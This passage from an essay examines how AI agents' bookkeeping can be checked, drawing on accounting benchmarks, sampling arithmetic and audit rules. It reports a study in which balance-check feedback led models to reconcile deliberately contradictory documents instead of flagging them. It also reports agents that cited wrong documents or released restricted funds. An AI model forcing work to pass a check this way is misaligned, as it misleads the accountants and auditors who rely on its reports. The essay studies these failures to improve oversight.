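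Mathematics supports the third step better than most fields, but even there the work needed to check a result varies enormously. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* compares two results from 2026. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials, was 216 characters long, and a person could check it by hand within a day. An OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős was about 125 pages long, and nine mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion paper to explain it. The Riemann proof was easy to test but almost impossible to review. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

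### What a program can check in a set of books

Bookkeepers have had a mechanical test for more than five hundred years. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. A program can confirm this almost instantly, redo the arithmetic, and match the cash account against the bank statement. These tests take so little computing time that nobody has to choose which entries to test, and King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* mentions firms that test every journal entry.

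Many errors leave the totals equal, however. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, give an example from an invented law firm, which owed $23,500 to contract attorneys for work on a client's case. The firm should have recorded the cost as an advance on the client's behalf, which is an asset, but recorded it as an ordinary expense:

| | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| In the books | Contract attorney fees (expense), $23,500 | Accounts payable, $23,500 |
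| Correct | Client cost advances (asset), $23,500 | Accounts payable, $23,500 |

Both versions balance, but the wrong one understates the firm's profit by $23,500. When Benchek and colleagues had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 look for this kind of error, it compared the account for client advances with the supporting ledger. Both showed zero, so the model concluded that the firm's accounts needed no correction. It had found the attorneys' bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them.

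Estimates are even harder to check. In December, a company has to estimate how much its customers owe but will never pay. A program can multiply the unpaid invoices by 3%, but it can't confirm that 3% is the right figure. A year later, the company can compare the estimate with what customers paid. A firm could use that comparison to judge an agent's estimates over time, but it comes too late for the accounts that relied on the estimate.

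A program also can't tell from matching totals whether the source documents are true. If an employee forges a supplier's invoice and the company pays it, the invoice, the ledger and the bank statement all agree. Auditors therefore have to consider where a document came from. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, gives examples of such checks in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). An agent can process a forged invoice without error and still produce false accounts, just as a valid Lean proof can answer the wrong question if the original was mistranslated.

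### What a clean sample shows

Where a program can't decide whether an entry is right, an accountant can review a random sample. If 5% of the entries in a large ledger are wrong, the probability that 59 randomly chosen entries are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. A higher error rate would make that probability lower. An accountant who finds no errors in 59 entries can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

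That is a lot to learn from perhaps a day's work, but in a ledger of 10,000 entries, nearly 500 could still be wrong, and one of them could be for a million dollars. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 clean entries, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Someone also has to work out the right treatment of every entry in the sample, so sampling reduces expert review but doesn't replace it. A clean sample from June is weak evidence about July if the company starts leasing its equipment in between.

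This kind of sampling is nearly useless for checking a proof. If one of 10,000 steps is false, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including it. That one step can invalidate the whole proof, so Lean's kernel has to check every step.

Public Accountant's *Why AI still flunks the accounting numbers* repeats a saying allegedly popular in Microsoft's Excel AI group: "Ninety-nine percent correct is 100 percent wrong." The saying fits mathematical proofs better than accounts, because auditors care whether errors are material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A $12 taxi fare in the wrong account isn't material. But a random sample of entries can easily miss the few large errors that matter.

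### How well agents do the work

The New York vendor Penrose ran an early test of AI on a company's books, AccountingBench, in 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes how Penrose gave models the task of closing a real software company's books month by month over a year, then compared their balances with a human CPA's. The strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month, but later their balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the data and had difficulty correcting their mistakes, so the errors compounded.

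Penrose's test covered one company, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. In July 2026 Mercor, an AI recruiting firm, released the APEX-Accounting benchmark with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. Accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten invented companies, with an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task. Nine models each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average.

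Far fewer attempts were completely correct. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than any other model. But no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks all eight times, and 93 of the 160 tasks were never completed by any model. Benchek and colleagues looked at low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that most failures were reasoning errors. The models often found the right documents and calculated the intermediate figures correctly, but then applied the wrong rule. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

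The gap between 21.5% and 2.6% helps explain how AI can solve old mathematics problems and still fail at bookkeeping. Public Accountant attributes the contrast to the kind of work, since mathematical research rewards creative leaps and accounting requires every step to follow a procedure. But checking also matters, because someone with a Lean checker can run an agent eight times, discard seven failed proofs and keep the one that passes. An accountant with eight different versions of the same month's books still has to find out which one is right, if any.

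APEX-Accounting probably understates how well agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Mercor selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reports that in a second Mercor study, 12 CPAs with an average of 5.5 years' experience averaged 37% on four month-end scenarios based on real company records. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, at a cost of $0.21, compared with $10.35 for a person.

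The scenarios involved finding figures in documents, doing calculations and filling in a table, all of which suit a model well. The CPAs' scores ranged from 0% to almost 90%, so an average over 12 people is weak evidence about accountants in general. Still, the result shows that human work is not an error-free standard. On closely specified tasks like these, having a tired junior accountant correct the model's answers could make them worse.

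### When passing the check makes the work worse

The clearest evidence that a check can mislead an agent comes from *FinBalance*, a university-led study by Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). They generated bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements for fictional businesses and had six models turn each bundle into journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. In those cases, the models were supposed to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

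Tumpati and colleagues then added a mechanical check. A program calculated the balance sheet that followed from the model's own entries, listed any differences from the one the model had submitted, and gave the model one chance to revise. For three models, this raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the same models became 13, 17 and 52 points worse at identifying contradictions.

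This part of the study used only 23 contradictory bundles. The smallest drop was three bundles, which could be chance, and the largest, for Claude Haiku 4.5, was 12. The drops probably occurred because the feedback was entirely about making figures agree, which encouraged the models to reconcile documents that nobody could properly reconcile. This could happen without the models trying to cheat. A firm could reduce the risk by having a separate agent look for contradictions before anyone runs the balance check.

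Correct figures can also lack proper support. When Gemini 3 Flash got an entry's accounts and amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations barely helped. Giving the model only the relevant documents cut the error rate by 26 points, so much of the difficulty was choosing between similar documents. An auditor tracing those entries would find the wrong invoice, even though the balance sheet was right.

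### What checking costs people

Reviewing AI's work already takes up people's time. An essay in Social Europe cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers had fixed or redone a colleague's work because it relied too heavily on AI. Among all respondents, 77% said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand.

These figures don't show whether checking takes more time than AI saves, but in bookkeeping it may not. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI-enabled software finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. They also moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to client communication and quality checks. Firms that choose such software may already be better run, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

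The essay's main worry is that accountants may get worse at catching errors once the tools become reliable. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, an accountant who reviews 50 a day will see an error about once every four working weeks. Few people can read attentively for that long without finding anything. The essay compares reviewers to airline pilots, whom US regulators urged in 2013 to fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their skills. The pilot example is evidence about lost skill more than lost attention, but a reviewer needs both skill and attention.

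Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that checking AI output also takes the expertise that AI was supposed to make less necessary. Its example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing invented citations. The firm's own review missed them, but opposing counsel found them. This is a good argument for automated tests, because a program could have checked whether each cited case existed. But a lawyer still has to decide whether a real case supports the argument.

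### Who is responsible for the result

Under American auditing rules, an audit team remains responsible for a task it assigns to a tool, according to Fieldguide, a vendor of audit software. Fieldguide also notes that the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specifically about AI. Firms therefore rely on general standards. They assume that these permit AI as long as they validate its work properly, according to CalCPA, the professional society for California's CPAs. Accounting Today quotes a PCAOB official as saying that professional scepticism, judgement, supervision and review "remain as fundamental as ever".

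Most auditors seem to agree. In a survey sponsored by the audit-software company Caseware, 73% of US respondents said auditors should always validate AI outputs they rely on for professional conclusions, IT-Online reports.

None of this requires a person to redo every calculation by hand. An auditor can use a program to check a thousand depreciation charges, as long as they understand what it tests, but they are still responsible if it tests the wrong thing. The Leiden Declaration takes much the same position on mathematics. The PCAOB's rules cover audits of public companies and broker-dealers, so they don't settle what duties a small firm has to a client whose books an AI agent keeps.

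### Combining tests with expert review

The argument for testing at scale works for any task whose answer a program can calculate or an expert can establish in advance. That doesn't cover every field, or even all of accounting. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* adds that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, so the problem may grow as people give AI more difficult work.

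Entrepreneur goes further than Sater's summary line, arguing that manual code review can't keep up at all. It cites outages at Amazon, including one that lost 120,000 orders. But Amazon blamed bypassed approvals, missing guardrails and changes released without formal review, so the example supports human review at least as well as it does automated testing.

Erik Nakamura, chief financial officer of the publisher Daily Journal, says in The Daily Upside's *Accounting's AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* that a reviewer has to check whether an analysis agrees with the underlying data, whether the accounting treatment is appropriate, and whether an apparent exception is a real problem or just missing information. A program can do most of the first check, but the other two need an accountant, who will have more time for them if programs handle the arithmetic.

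A sensible arrangement would be to run mechanical tests on every entry and have an accountant review the unusual or high-value ones, plus a random sample of the rest. First, the firm should try the agent on past months for which it already has correct books. *Checking AI's Answers Isn't the Same as Testing It* (Devine, 2026), published in the same magazine as Sater's article, advises firms on building a test before they hand a task to AI.

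APEX-Accounting shows how well such tests can scale. Once experts had written the criteria, a language model could mark all 11,520 attempts. On a sample of 1,687 criteria, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three experts 97.1% of the time. The experts' work was expensive, but marking each further attempt cost little. However, this worked because experts had already solved every task, and no such solutions exist for next month's books.

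A firm should also keep its test cases private. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, has tested 21 models on spreadsheet problems. He never publishes his prompts, because he expects AI companies to train their models on them.

Someone still has to learn enough accounting to write the tests and review the difficult entries. According to The Daily Upside, PwC projected in an internal presentation that it would hire about a third fewer junior US associates by 2028, partly because of AI. Accountants have traditionally learned to spot mistakes while working in those junior jobs. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, expects mock audits and tax returns to replace some of that experience. A firm could plant known errors in these exercises and give the same exercises to its agents. It could also plant a few errors in its ordinary review work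 to test whether its experienced reviewers are still paying attention.
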